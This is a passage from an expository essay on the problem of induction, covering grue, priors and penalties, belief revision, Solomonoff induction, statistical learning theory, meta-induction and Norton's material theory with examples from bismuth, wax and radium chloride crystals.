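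The same analysis applies to Goodman's riddle. Let grue(t) be the hypothesis that emeralds are green until the t-th examination and blue from then on. Suppose that either some grue(t) is true or all emeralds are green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two learners. The first conjectures that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears. The blue emerald identifies the correct grue hypothesis, so this learner changes its mind at most once. The second always conjectures the next grue hypothesis that the data allow. After ten green emeralds it expects the eleventh to be blue, and if all emeralds are green it is wrong forever. It has a best consistent hypothesis at every stage, but its ranking is not a list, because "all emeralds are green" comes after infinitely many rivals. On a list, that hypothesis would have some finite place k, and the learner would reach it after at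 most k − 1 changes of mind.

Some hypotheses are consistent with any finite body of data, such as the encyclopedia's examples "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". A learner that ranks only these two keeps its first choice whatever it sees. It could instead switch whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour, which works in the long run. It could also rank finer hypotheses in the order "no black swans", "no white swans", "exactly one black swan", "exactly one white swan", and so on, which works too. Baltag and colleagues prove that if any learner can reliably settle on the answer to a question, so can one that ranks suitably refined hypotheses, though the ranking may not be well-founded.

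### Priors and penalties

A prior gives each hypothesis a probability P(h). Bayes' rule then updates it in proportion to the *likelihood* P(E | h), which is the probability of the evidence E if h is true:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) P(h) / P(E).

Another form adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. The learner adopts the hypothesis with the smallest value of

misfit(h) + λ × complexity(h),

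where λ sets how much extra misfit the learner will accept to avoid one more unit of complexity. Structural risk minimisation, a method from statistical learning theory, has this form.

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows how the two forms are related:

−log₂ P(h | E) = −log₂ P(E | h) − log₂ P(h) + log₂ P(E).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis has the smallest sum of the first two terms. The first term measures misfit in bits, and the second is a penalty. A penalty of L bits corresponds to a prior proportional to 2^(−L), and a penalty of λL bits corresponds to a prior proportional to 2^(−λL). L may be the length of a hypothesis in some code, or its Kolmogorov complexity.

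Suppose a code assigns the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 to hypotheses A, B, C and D. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The corresponding ranking puts A first, B second, and C and D tied for third.

Now a reliable observation rules out A. The ranking still has B above C and D, so the learner adopts B. Dividing the remaining priors by their total of 1/2 gives posteriors of 1/2 for B and 1/4 each for C and D. These also favour B, but they show that B is twice as probable as C, and only as probable as C and D together. The ranking doesn't contain this information. Priors of 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same ranking, but B would have a probability of 0.8 after A was ruled out.

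Next, the learner takes a reading from an instrument that is right 80% of the time. The reading matches what C predicts and is the opposite of what B and D predict. Its likelihood is 0.8 under C and 0.2 under B or D, so the misfit is −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits for C and −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 bits for each of B and D.

| Hypothesis | Code length (bits) | Prior | Posterior without A | Length plus misfit (bits) | Posterior after the reading |
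|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4.32 | 2/7 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3.32 | 4/7 |
| D | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5.32 | 1/7 |

C's total is now one bit lower than B's, so C has gone from less probable than B to twice as probable. A learner that has only the ranking can't make this change. The reading doesn't contradict B, since the instrument may be wrong, so the learner keeps B even after a thousand more readings like it. If the learner treated the reading as certain, it would discard B and D, either of which may be true.

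On an infinite set of hypotheses, a prior also limits the possible rankings. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/p hypotheses can have a prior of p or more. Suppose the data contain no errors and each hypothesis predicts them with certainty. If the correct hypothesis has prior p, a learner that adopts the most probable consistent hypothesis, with a fixed rule for ties, can change its mind at most 1/p − 1 times. For a ten-bit hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024, that is at most 1,023 changes. A prior that gives every hypothesis some weight therefore works much like a list, in which only finitely many hypotheses come before any given one. No such prior can reproduce the ranking that prefers ever larger numbers, or the one that puts every grue hypothesis above green.

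### Evidence that both hypotheses entail

Suppose two hypotheses, g and b, both entail the evidence E. Then P(E | g) = P(E | b) = 1, and by Bayes' rule

P(g | E) / P(b | E) = [P(g) / P(E)] / [P(b) / P(E)] = P(g) / P(b).

The evidence multiplies both probabilities by 1/P(E), so their odds don't change. Likewise, B was twice as probable as C before and after the learner ruled out A.

Masrani (2019), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, follows the philosopher Karl Popper in concluding that probabilistic induction is impossible. He compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Any number of white swans in Austria raises the probability of both claims by the same factor, so our initial ranking of the two is, in Popper's words, "unshakable by any favourable evidence". Masrani adds that people do discover general laws,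 so human thinking can't be a product of the probability calculus.

The derivation is correct, but it covers only evidence that both hypotheses entail. A single white swan in Hungary eliminates the violet hypothesis. Elimination can also make a hypothesis more probable without changing its odds against any surviving rival. If "all emeralds are green" has a prior of 1/2 and grue(t) has a prior of 1/2^(t+1) (1/4 for grue(1), 1/8 for grue(2), and so on), then ten green emeralds leave the odds of green against grue(11) unchanged at 2,048 to 1. But they also eliminate the first ten grue hypotheses, which raises the probability of green from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025. With any other prior above zero, the probability of green also approaches 1 if only green emeralds appear, though it may take much longer.

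Evidence can also reweight hypotheses it doesn't eliminate, as the noisy reading did with B and C. Masrani anticipates the objection that a likelihood may be below 1, and replies that a law is not general unless it makes its instances certain. But many hypotheses in science are statistical. The claim that a coin lands heads 90% of the time entails no particular sequence of tosses, and a run of tails makes it less probable than the claim that the coin is fair. Even a universal law entails an instrument reading only if the instrument is working.

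The argument shows only that when two hypotheses both entail all the evidence so far, any preference between them comes from the prior. The counting proof already implies this, and it also applies to learners that don't use probabilities. It doesn't follow that human thinking isn't probabilistic. People who found "white everywhere" far more likely than "violet outside Austria" before seeing any swans would still find it more likely afterward, as Bayes' rule requires.

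### Plausibility orders

Logicians who study belief revision rank *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, by how plausible an agent finds them. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, by Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, builds on a similar model by Yoav Shoham, in which the order may be partial and expresses how normal each world is. "If α, normally β" holds when β is true in all the most normal worlds where α is true. An agent who learns that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, because Tweety flies in all the most normal worlds where it is a bird. If the agent then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion without changing the order, because Tweety doesn't fly in the most normal worlds where it is a penguin.

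This use of the order also depends on how the less normal worlds are ranked. In the most normal worlds Tweety isn't a penguin, so "normally, Tweety either isn't a penguin or flies" is true whether or not penguins fly. To work out what to expect of a penguin, the agent has to compare the less normal worlds in which Tweety is one, just as a learner that has to give up hypothesis A needs to know that B comes next.

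An agent may also change the order as evidence comes in. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing so. *Conditioning* deletes every world that the new evidence contradicts. *Lexicographic revision* keeps those worlds but moves them below all the worlds that fit the evidence. *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible of the worlds that fit the evidence to the top and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

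Minimal revision can make an agent lose track of earlier evidence. One example amounts to an agent drawing balls from a bag to learn whether it contains only red balls, only blue balls, or both. Since draws of one colour never rule out a mixed bag, the agent has to start by ranking both single-colour worlds as more plausible than the mixed one. After a red ball, "only red" moves to the top of the ranking. After a blue ball, the most plausible world containing blue balls moves to the top, and that is "only blue", even though the agent has already seen a red ball. The mixed world never reaches the top. Under conditioning, the red ball eliminates "only blue" and the blue ball eliminates "only red", which leaves the mixed world, the correct answer.

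With error-free data, conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed from exactly the same initial orders. But a single false report makes a conditioning agent permanently delete the true world, whereas lexicographic revision recovers if there are finitely many errors and a later report corrects each one. Baccini and colleagues show that minimal revision can fail under those conditions with as few as four possible worlds.

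*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes a theorem by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin that no sensible rule for turning probabilities into beliefs makes AGM, the standard theory of belief revision (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), match Bayes' rule. Under any such rule, an agent that updates its probabilities and then forms beliefs can reach different beliefs than if it had formed beliefs first and then revised them.

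Hypotheses A to D illustrate the conflict. Suppose an agent believes that the truth is among the most probable hypotheses, including just enough of them to reach a total probability of 70%. At first it believes "A or B", which has probability 3/4. Then it learns that A is false. This is compatible with its belief, so in AGM revision it combines the two and concludes B. But if it updates its probabilities first, B has a probability of only 1/2, so the agent has to include C and D as well. Kelly and Lin respond by giving up the AGM postulates and proposing a different method of revision and a rule for belief based on odds.

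### Choosing an order

A theorem can show whether a given order leads to the truth, and how quickly, if the learner's aims and assumptions are clear. Convergence alone constrains a learner very little in the short run. In Goodman's riddle, a learner can expect the next emerald to be blue until it has seen a million green ones, and only then switch to "all emeralds are green". It will still settle on the truth, because a blue emerald at any point reveals which grue hypothesis is correct.

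Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001) therefore adds further aims, such as reaching the truth quickly and changing one's mind as seldom as possible. In one example, a physicist wants to know whether a certain particle exists, and assumes that some experiment will eventually detect it if it does. If she denies that it exists until an experiment detects it, she changes her mind at most once. If she starts by asserting that it exists, she may have to change her mind twice. She must switch to denying it after enough experiments fail to detect it, since otherwise she would never be right if the particle didn't exist. The next experiment may then detect it, and she would have to switch back.

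The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalises this with a measure of simplicity. A hypothesis gets rank 0 if some finite set of data would rule out all the others. Once those hypotheses are removed, any that finite data would single out from the remainder get rank 1, and so on. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. If a problem has a fixed limit on the number of changes of mind it requires, a learner can keep to that limit only if it adopts no hypothesis except the uniquely simplest one consistent with the data, though it may withhold judgement. A blue emerald can single out a grue hypothesis, but no finite number of green emeralds can single out "all emeralds are green" while grue hypotheses remain. Green is therefore simpler, and someone who speaks in terms of grue and bleen would get the same result, because the ranks depend only on which data rule out which hypotheses.

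The hypothesis favoured by the aim of changing one's mind as little as possible depends on which possibilities the learner considers. Suppose that emeralds are either green for ever, or green for the first four examinations and blue ever after, or green for four, blue for a while, and then green for good. After four green emeralds, a learner that expects only blue from now on needs at most one change of mind. One that expects only green may need two, first when blue emeralds appear and again when green ones return. The aim therefore favours the second possibility, grue(5), in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other versions of the riddle in which grue is favoured.

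No theorem of this kind determines which possibilities a learner should take seriously, or whether stable opinions matter more than reaching the truth early. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) allows agents to start with different plausibility orders, so two agents who see the same emeralds and revise their beliefs by the same method may still disagree about the colour of the next one.

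## Arguments for one preference that fits every problem

Several researchers have argued that one order of hypotheses, or one way of choosing an order, is right for every problem. Because they accept the counting proof, they promise something weaker than success in every situation, such as doing nearly as well as any rival or changing one's mind no more often than necessary.

### Weighting programs by length

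In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that a learner should treat every computer program as a hypothesis and give shorter programs more weight. His followers make strong claims for this idea, now called Solomonoff induction. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their textbook that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction (quoted in Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

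The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Each program i gives a probability to each possible next bit. Multiplying the probabilities that it gave to the bits that actually came up yields ν_i(x), the probability it gave to the whole sequence x. Its *log loss* on x is

L(ν_i, x) = log₂(1/ν_i(x)).

A program that gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and infinite if it is 0.

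A program that is ℓ_i bits long gets the weight w_i = 2^(−ℓ_i), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. The learner predicts with the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w_iν_i(x). Taking logarithms gives

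L(ξ, x) ≤ L(ν_i, x) + log₂(1/w_i) = L(ν_i, x) + ℓ_i.

The mixture's extra loss compared with program i, which learning theorists call its *regret*, is therefore at most ℓ_i bits. This bound holds for sequences of any length, even if an opponent chooses the bits.

Suppose a ten-bit program predicts some sequence perfectly. The mixture then loses at most ten bits in total. Every time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so it can do this at most ten times.

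Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for calling such a mixture universal. The first is reliability. If a computable process generates the sequence, even one that involves chance, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This assumes that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, only statisticians are limited to what is computable. The second reason is optimality. If the methods people can use are all computable, the mixture predicts nearly as well as any of them, whatever nature is like.

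### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In most languages, a program that predicts green emeralds forever is shorter than one that switches to predicting blue ones at time t. But someone could design a language with a short command for the switch and no short way to write "green forever".

Defenders reply with the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it has an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length. Changing the language therefore adds at most a constant to the length of any program, and enough evidence can outweigh that constant.

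However, the constant in the invariance theorem can be as large as we like. Suppose an interpreter for either of two languages takes 1,000 bits to write in the other. A learner using one language could favour green over grue by a factor of 2^1000, while a learner using the other favoured grue by the same factor. Observing green emeralds before time t would leave those odds unchanged, so the two learners would still disagree on the day of the switch. Sterkenburg points out that the theorem's bound is informative only if we fix the two languages first and let the sequence grow, because for any fixed sequence we can choose two languages that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

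Every prior corresponds to a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable sequences, so we can present any prior as a preference for simplicity. The word *simplicity* can therefore stand for any preference, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes. The paper also cites a proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a suitable choice of language can give Solomonoff's prior any shape on sequences of a given finite length.

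The bound also doesn't depend on simplicity. It holds for any positive weights that add up to at most 1, so a learner who gave the most weight to a few long programs would have the same kind of guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that the mixture is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and he doubts that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, adds anything. Any prior on an infinite list must give some programs very little weight, and the bound doesn't determine which ones.

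### Putnam's diagonal argument

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture. Some programs run forever without producing their next bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A learner adding up the programs' predictions therefore can't always tell whether a program that hasn't produced its next bit ever will.

Putnam's argument shows that this is more than a fault in Solomonoff's design. Putnam, who was criticising Carnap's inductive logic, defeated a predictor by always writing down the opposite of its prediction. Sterkenburg restates the argument as a conflict between two requirements, that a universal predictor should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly and that it should itself be computable. No predictor can meet both. If the predictor gives probabilities, we always write down a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less. It then loses at least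 a million bits in a million steps, while a program that follows our construction loses none.

We could add that program to a computable mixture, but the larger mixture would still be computable, so there would also be a sequence that it predicts badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that the program that beats a predictor on such a sequence needs only about as much computing time as the predictor itself.

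Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous, included programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list all of these programs, and it can approximate from below the probability that their mixture gives to any sequence, since running the programs longer can only raise the estimate. The mixture itself belongs to the class of priors that computers can approximate this way, so it seems to escape Putnam's argument.

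Approximation from below fails when the learner has to predict. The probability that the next bit is 1 is a ratio of two numbers that can each be approximated from below, but as both estimates rise, their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computer can approximate these predictions from below. If one could, we could feed the predictor 1s until its estimate for another 1 rose above 1/2, which must happen eventually because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable. We would then make the next bit 0 and repeat the process. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor was wrong infinitely often, which contradicts its reliability.

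Anyone who uses an approximation must stop it at some point and issue a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies. Without such a rule, no computer can carry out the method.

Solomonoff called his method "a kind of 'gold standard'" that practical systems could approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice close to empty, because for any computable method, there is a language and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. He also draws on a dilemma posed by the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders answer the objection about computability by pointing to approximations, and the objection about language by pointing to long-run agreement. But two computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders can't give both answers.

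### Background information as an oracle

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that no hypothesis is simple in an absolute sense. They replace simplicity with *accessibility*, an idea they take from Gerhard Schurz. The shorter the instruction needed to retrieve information, the more accessible that information is. *Hamlet* is a long text, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with one line of code, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

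They therefore give the learner an *oracle*, a store of data q that programs can read. It might hold a snapshot of the web, including programming languages, software libraries and trained models. They call a universal computer equipped with q an *information vantage point*. The learner still weights programs by their length, but a program can now be short because it uses something in q. The resulting mixture is written M^q. If q contains several programming languages, using any one of them takes only the few bits needed to point to it.

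Now let μ_p be a rival predictor with code p. To measure how much the rival knows about the data x that isn't already in q, the authors define

MI^q(p : x) = L(M^q, x) − L(M^(p,q), x).

This is the number of bits that the mixture would save on x if it could read p as well as q. A mixture that can read p includes the rival among its programs at a small fixed cost c, so its loss is at most L(μ_p, x) + c. Substituting this into the definition gives the regret theorem:

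L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

A rival can thus do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with x built in loses nothing, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code contains x. A rival with some other 1,000 tosses built in has a long program but no information about x, so it can't do much better than M^q. The original bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program, would have allowed it a lead of 1,000 bits.

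A second theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to create much information about x that isn't already in q. The authors conclude that nobody working from q can design a predictor that substantially outperforms M^q. They don't claim that M^q will predict well. They also prove a bound for data generated by a computable process, but they consider it weaker because the process may not be simple from the learner's point of view.

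The guarantee also ignores computing time. Running every program in parallel, with shares of time that shrink as programs get longer, takes roughly 2^100 times as long as a fast 100-bit program to compete with it. The guarantee is further limited to log loss, which rewards a learner for hedging. If the learner must name the next bit, a Putnam-style sequence can make M^q wrong every time. Over 1,000 bits, M^q then makes 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" makes no more than 500. Both rules are extremely short, so the bound fails. The authors reply that such a sequence seems unnatural, because constructing it requires the uncomputable M^q, and they speculate that a wider bound may exist.

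The theorem holds whatever data q contains. People who had always spoken of grue and bleen would have a q in which the grue rule was easier to find. If green took 50 bits to define in their terms, their extra loss against someone who predicts green would be at most about 50 bits plus a constant. This is very little over a lifetime of predictions, but it could still mean being almost certain of the wrong colour tomorrow. Adding as much data as possible to q is not enough either. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible book, which would be no help as an oracle because the directions to a book would be as long as the book.

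People who share the same records must still choose how to use them. Suppose the records are a very long run of 0s. If the learner treats the run as the start of the sequence it is predicting, its probability for a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If it places the run in q and starts afresh, that probability stays above some fixed level however long the run is, because the learner is now compared with its rivals only on what comes next. Treating the run as part of the sequence is better for keeping total loss low over a lifetime, while placing it in q limits the regret on each new problem separately.

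Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for one particular universal machine amounts to an argument for one particular inductive bias. The oracle version gives a general reason for its choice: leaving out information one has can lead to worse results. But people with different information who follow this reasoning will arrive at different rankings. Using all the information one has may be sound advice for everybody, but it doesn't make green a better hypothesis than grue for a learner whose records favour grue.

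### Simple classes of hypotheses

Statistical learning theory offers a different defence of simplicity, based on classes of hypotheses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* illustrates it with a shopper who wants to pick good mangoes by their colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and each hypothesis marks off the region where the mangoes are good. The shopper might consider only regions with straight boundaries, or allow more complicated ones.

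Straight lines can separate three mangoes, plotted as points, into two groups in every possible way unless the points lie on one line. They can't do this for any four, so their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of capacity, is three. Polynomial boundaries of unlimited degree can separate any number of distinct points in every way, so their capacity is infinite.

A hypothesis's *sample error* is the share of the sample it mislabels, and its *true risk* is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source. A sample is representative to within ε if the two differ by at most ε for every hypothesis in the class. A class has *uniform convergence* if, for any ε and any level of confidence short of certainty, a large enough sample will be representative to within ε with that confidence, whatever the source. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that, for yes-or-no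 labels, a class has this property if and only if its capacity is finite. A class that can fit any labels will always contain a hypothesis that fits the accidents of the sample.

Uniform convergence justifies empirical risk minimisation, the rule of choosing the hypothesis with the lowest sample error. If every hypothesis in the class has a sample error within ε of its true risk, then the true risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most ε above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, which in turn is at most ε above the best hypothesis's true risk. The true risk of the chosen hypothesis is therefore at most 2ε above the lowest in the class.

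The best one available may still be poor. A shopper who considers only straight lines will never do well if the good mangoes lie inside a circle. *Structural risk minimisation* deals with this by using a series of classes, H₁ to H_n, with increasing capacity. The learner adds a penalty to each hypothesis's sample error and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. For finite classes and m independent examples, a suitable penalty for class i is

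√(ln(n|H_i|/δ) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis's true risk is at most its total. Dividing δ by n makes this guarantee hold for all the classes at once.

Suppose one class has 1,000 hypotheses and another has a trillion, with δ = 0.05. The best sample error is 12% in the small class and 8% in the large one.

| Examples | Small class: error + penalty | Large class: error + penalty | Choice |
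|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% + 7.3% = 19.3% | 8% + 12.5% = 20.5% | Small |
| 10,000 | 12% + 2.3% = 14.3% | 8% + 4.0% = 12.0% | Large |

With 1,000 examples, the large class's better fit could easily be an accident. With 10,000, the learner has reason to trust it.

Only the number of hypotheses in a class affects the penalty, as with the 361 straight lines and the 361 tailored cubics. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* stresses the difference between simple classes and simple hypotheses. Short descriptions are scarce, so a class of hypotheses with short descriptions is small and has low capacity. But a small class can consist entirely of hypotheses with very long descriptions, and it has the same guarantee. The computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental".

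Counting parameters can also mislead. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite. A large α can make the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on a suitably placed set of points, however many there are.

Some bounds seem to favour particular hypotheses. The usual bound for linear predictors, for example, grows with the largest weights the class allows, which suggests that small weights are better. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that this is an artefact of the proof. A class's capacity depends on how widely its members are spread out, and adding one fixed function to every member leaves that capacity unchanged, as reversing labels does. A class centred on some large set of weights therefore does just as well as the same class centred on zero.

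*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* accepts the obvious objection that the theory leaves the choice of classes, and their order, to the user, but treats this limit as a strength. The philosopher John Norton, who objects to universal rules of induction, holds that preferences for simplicity rest on factual assumptions about a domain. The paper replies that the theory's argument for simplicity does not assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. A statistician who expects the truth to be complicated still has reason to start with a small class when data are scarce, because the sample error would be a poor guide to the true risk if the class were large.

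### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly defends simplicity on grounds of efficiency. A learner that always adopts the simplest theory compatible with the evidence minimizes its worst-case number of *retractions*, or changes of mind. Schulte's example of the physicist and the undetected particle is an argument of this kind. It uses the *minimax* standard from decision theory, which compares methods by their worst outcomes, and it supports a version of Occam's razor: we shouldn't posit observable things before we observe them.

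The same reasoning covers several particles. Suppose the physicist knows that there are at most three undetected kinds, and that experiments will eventually find every kind that exists. If she always believes in exactly the kinds found so far, she retracts at most three times. If she starts by positing one unseen kind, she may have to give it up after years without a detection. All three kinds may then turn up one after another, bringing her to four retractions. If the number of kinds has no known limit and the true number is k, she retracts at most k times under the first policy and at most k + 1 times under the second.

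This argument needs no prior, and it treats the hypotheses equally at the start. Its verdicts also don't depend on language, since people who use "grue" and "bleen" get the same ones as people who use "green" and "blue".

But the argument concerns how a method reaches the truth, and gives no reason to think that the simplest theory is true now. The physicist may be wrong until the next particle is detected. Learning theorists concede this to the sceptic, but reply that every method that eventually reaches the truth runs the same risk, and that some methods also make avoidable reversals.

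The aim of avoiding retractions doesn't always favour one theory. An example is the earlier question of whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Whichever answer a learner currently gives, a long enough run of the other colour will force it to switch, and this can happen any number of times. Every method that eventually gets the answer right therefore has no upper limit on its retractions. Neither answer is simpler, because the two colours are interchangeable in the problem.

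In other problems, different kinds of simplicity conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that Schulte developed for finding conservation laws in particle physics. The method selects laws that allow every observed reaction and forbid as many others as possible, and on the available data its predictions match those of the laws physicists use. Sometimes, though, a theorist can reduce the number of laws only by positing more hidden particles. According to the encyclopedia, learning theory doesn't aim to describe a universal inductive method. Its recommendations depend on the question and on the inquirer's background assumptions and goals.

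### Learning from the record of other methods

Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without claiming that it will succeed. His *straight rule* estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If the frequency approaches a limit, the rule's estimates will approach it too, and if there is no limit, no rule could find one. Schulte notes that this argument covers only one kind of inference, the estimation of frequencies.

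Schurz applies the same strategy to methods of prediction. His *meta-inductivist* tracks how well other methods have predicted and bases its own predictions on theirs, giving more weight to methods with better records. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best accessible method, whatever the world is like. The supporting proofs come from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, and the bound for Solomonoff's mixture is one of its basic results.

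For example, suppose 1,000 methods are accessible and each starts with a weight of 1/1,000. The total log loss from predicting with their mixture is at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, more than that of the best method. Over a million predictions, that is at most about 0.00001 bits each. The learner doesn't need to know in advance whether the best method is ordinary induction, reading tea leaves or something nobody expected.

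This gives a partial answer to Hume. If scientific methods have predicted better than tea leaves so far, the meta-inductivist has reason to rely on them more, and that reason doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. If tea leaves start to predict better, the weights will shift towards them.

Doing nearly as well as the best accessible method doesn't make a learner reliable. If the sequence consists of fair coin tosses, every accessible method will do badly, and so will the meta-inductivist. If every accessible method predicts that tomorrow's emeralds will be green and they turn out to be blue, a mixture of those methods will be wrong too. A method that has next year's results built in would do better, but nobody can use it, which is why Schurz restricts the comparison to accessible methods.

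A learner that adapts gains a lot in a few regular histories and loses a little in many irregular ones. It can therefore be sometimes far ahead of its rivals and never far behind, yet no better on average, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. In the earlier example of three mornings of oatmeal, suppose one learner predicts that every bowl will be tasty, and another predicts whatever has been more common so far and says "tasty" when there is a tie. If all three bowls are bad, the second learner gets two more right than the first. It gets one fewer right in each of two mixed histories (bad, tasty, tasty and bad, tasty, bad), and the two learners tie in the other five. Each gets twelve predictions right over the eight histories.

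The oatmeal learner also shows why a meta-inductivist should blend predictions. If bad and tasty bowls alternate, starting with a bad one, a learner who follows the majority is wrong every morning, while "always tasty" and "always bad" are each right half the time. A learner who blends the two predictions avoids this by hedging between them.

The meta-inductivist still has to choose initial weights for the accessible methods. These can be equal only if the list of methods is finite. With an infinite list, some methods must start with more weight than others, so the meta-inductivist must again decide which to prefer. Choosing which methods to include in a finite list also involves a preference. For instance, if the list contains several versions of the same method, that method gets a larger share of the initial weight.

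The table sets out what each argument guarantees and how far it settles the choice of a ranking.

| Argument | Guarantee | Main assumption | Does it fix one ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Extra log loss against any program is at most the program's length | Unlimited computation | Only after someone chooses a language |
| Solomonoff induction with an oracle | No rival does much better unless it has information about the data that the oracle lacks | Unlimited computation, with log loss as the measure | One for each vantage point |
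| Structural risk minimisation | True risk is probably no higher than sample error plus a penalty | Independent examples from one unchanging source | No, it uses whichever series of classes the user supplies |
| Kelly's efficiency argument | The fewest retractions in the worst case | A fixed set of possibilities, one of which is true | One for each problem, though it may leave ties |
| Schurz's meta-induction | Nearly as good as the best accessible method | The learner can see the other methods' predictions and records | No, it combines whichever methods are accessible |

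## Case studies from science

Most arguments for a universal preference leave the learner to supply something, such as a language, a series of classes or a list of methods. John Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that in science, facts about the subject under study supply the missing part, and that no universal rule could replace them.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two arguments. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", which philosophers call *enumerative induction*. Chemistry texts routinely report an element's melting point from measurements on a few samples, but nobody should do the same for wax. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of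 induction.

Norton explains this case with a fact about chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls a fact that licenses an induction its *material postulate*. His view is the *material theory of induction*, and its slogan is "All induction is local". A *formal* theory instead separates good inductions from bad ones with a template that can be applied to any subject matter. He also counts Bayesian theories as formal, because they supply a template for degrees of belief.

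A defender of enumerative induction could add a condition to exclude wax, such as requiring the As to form a uniform class. But it is hard to say what "uniform" means without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax. If it means only "suitable for enumerative induction", the amended rule is circular. To exclude grue, Willard Quine proposed that the terms must name natural kinds. Norton replies that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories.

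A material postulate is an inductive bias, since it favours one generalisation over others that fit the same samples. But it doesn't always fit Mitchell's definition, in which a bias is a set of premises that allow the prediction to be deduced. Some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points, so the postulate is only that samples are *generally* alike, and the conclusion about bismuth could still be false.

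### Radium chloride

Norton works through a longer example in a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*. Marie Curie had to process several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. The last step was to separate radium chloride from barium chloride, which behaves similarly. Radium chloride is less soluble, so more of it ends up in the crystals when a solution cools. Curie carried out several thousand crystallisations.

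Marie Curie's 1903 dissertation has only a few sentences on the form of radium chloride crystals. She reported that they look exactly like those of barium chloride. She had seen only specks of the substance, yet she presented this as a fact about radium chloride in general. Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim with equal confidence in a survey ten years later.

Few descriptions of one crystal hold for every crystal of the same substance. One grain of common salt may be a perfect cube, but salt can also form octahedra if urea is present. Crystallographers needed a description that fits all samples of a substance, and they settled on the crystal's axes. A cube and a regular octahedron both have three perpendicular axes of equal length, so both belong to the cubic system. Barium chloride belongs to the monoclinic system, which has three unequal axes, two of them at an oblique angle and the third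 perpendicular to both.

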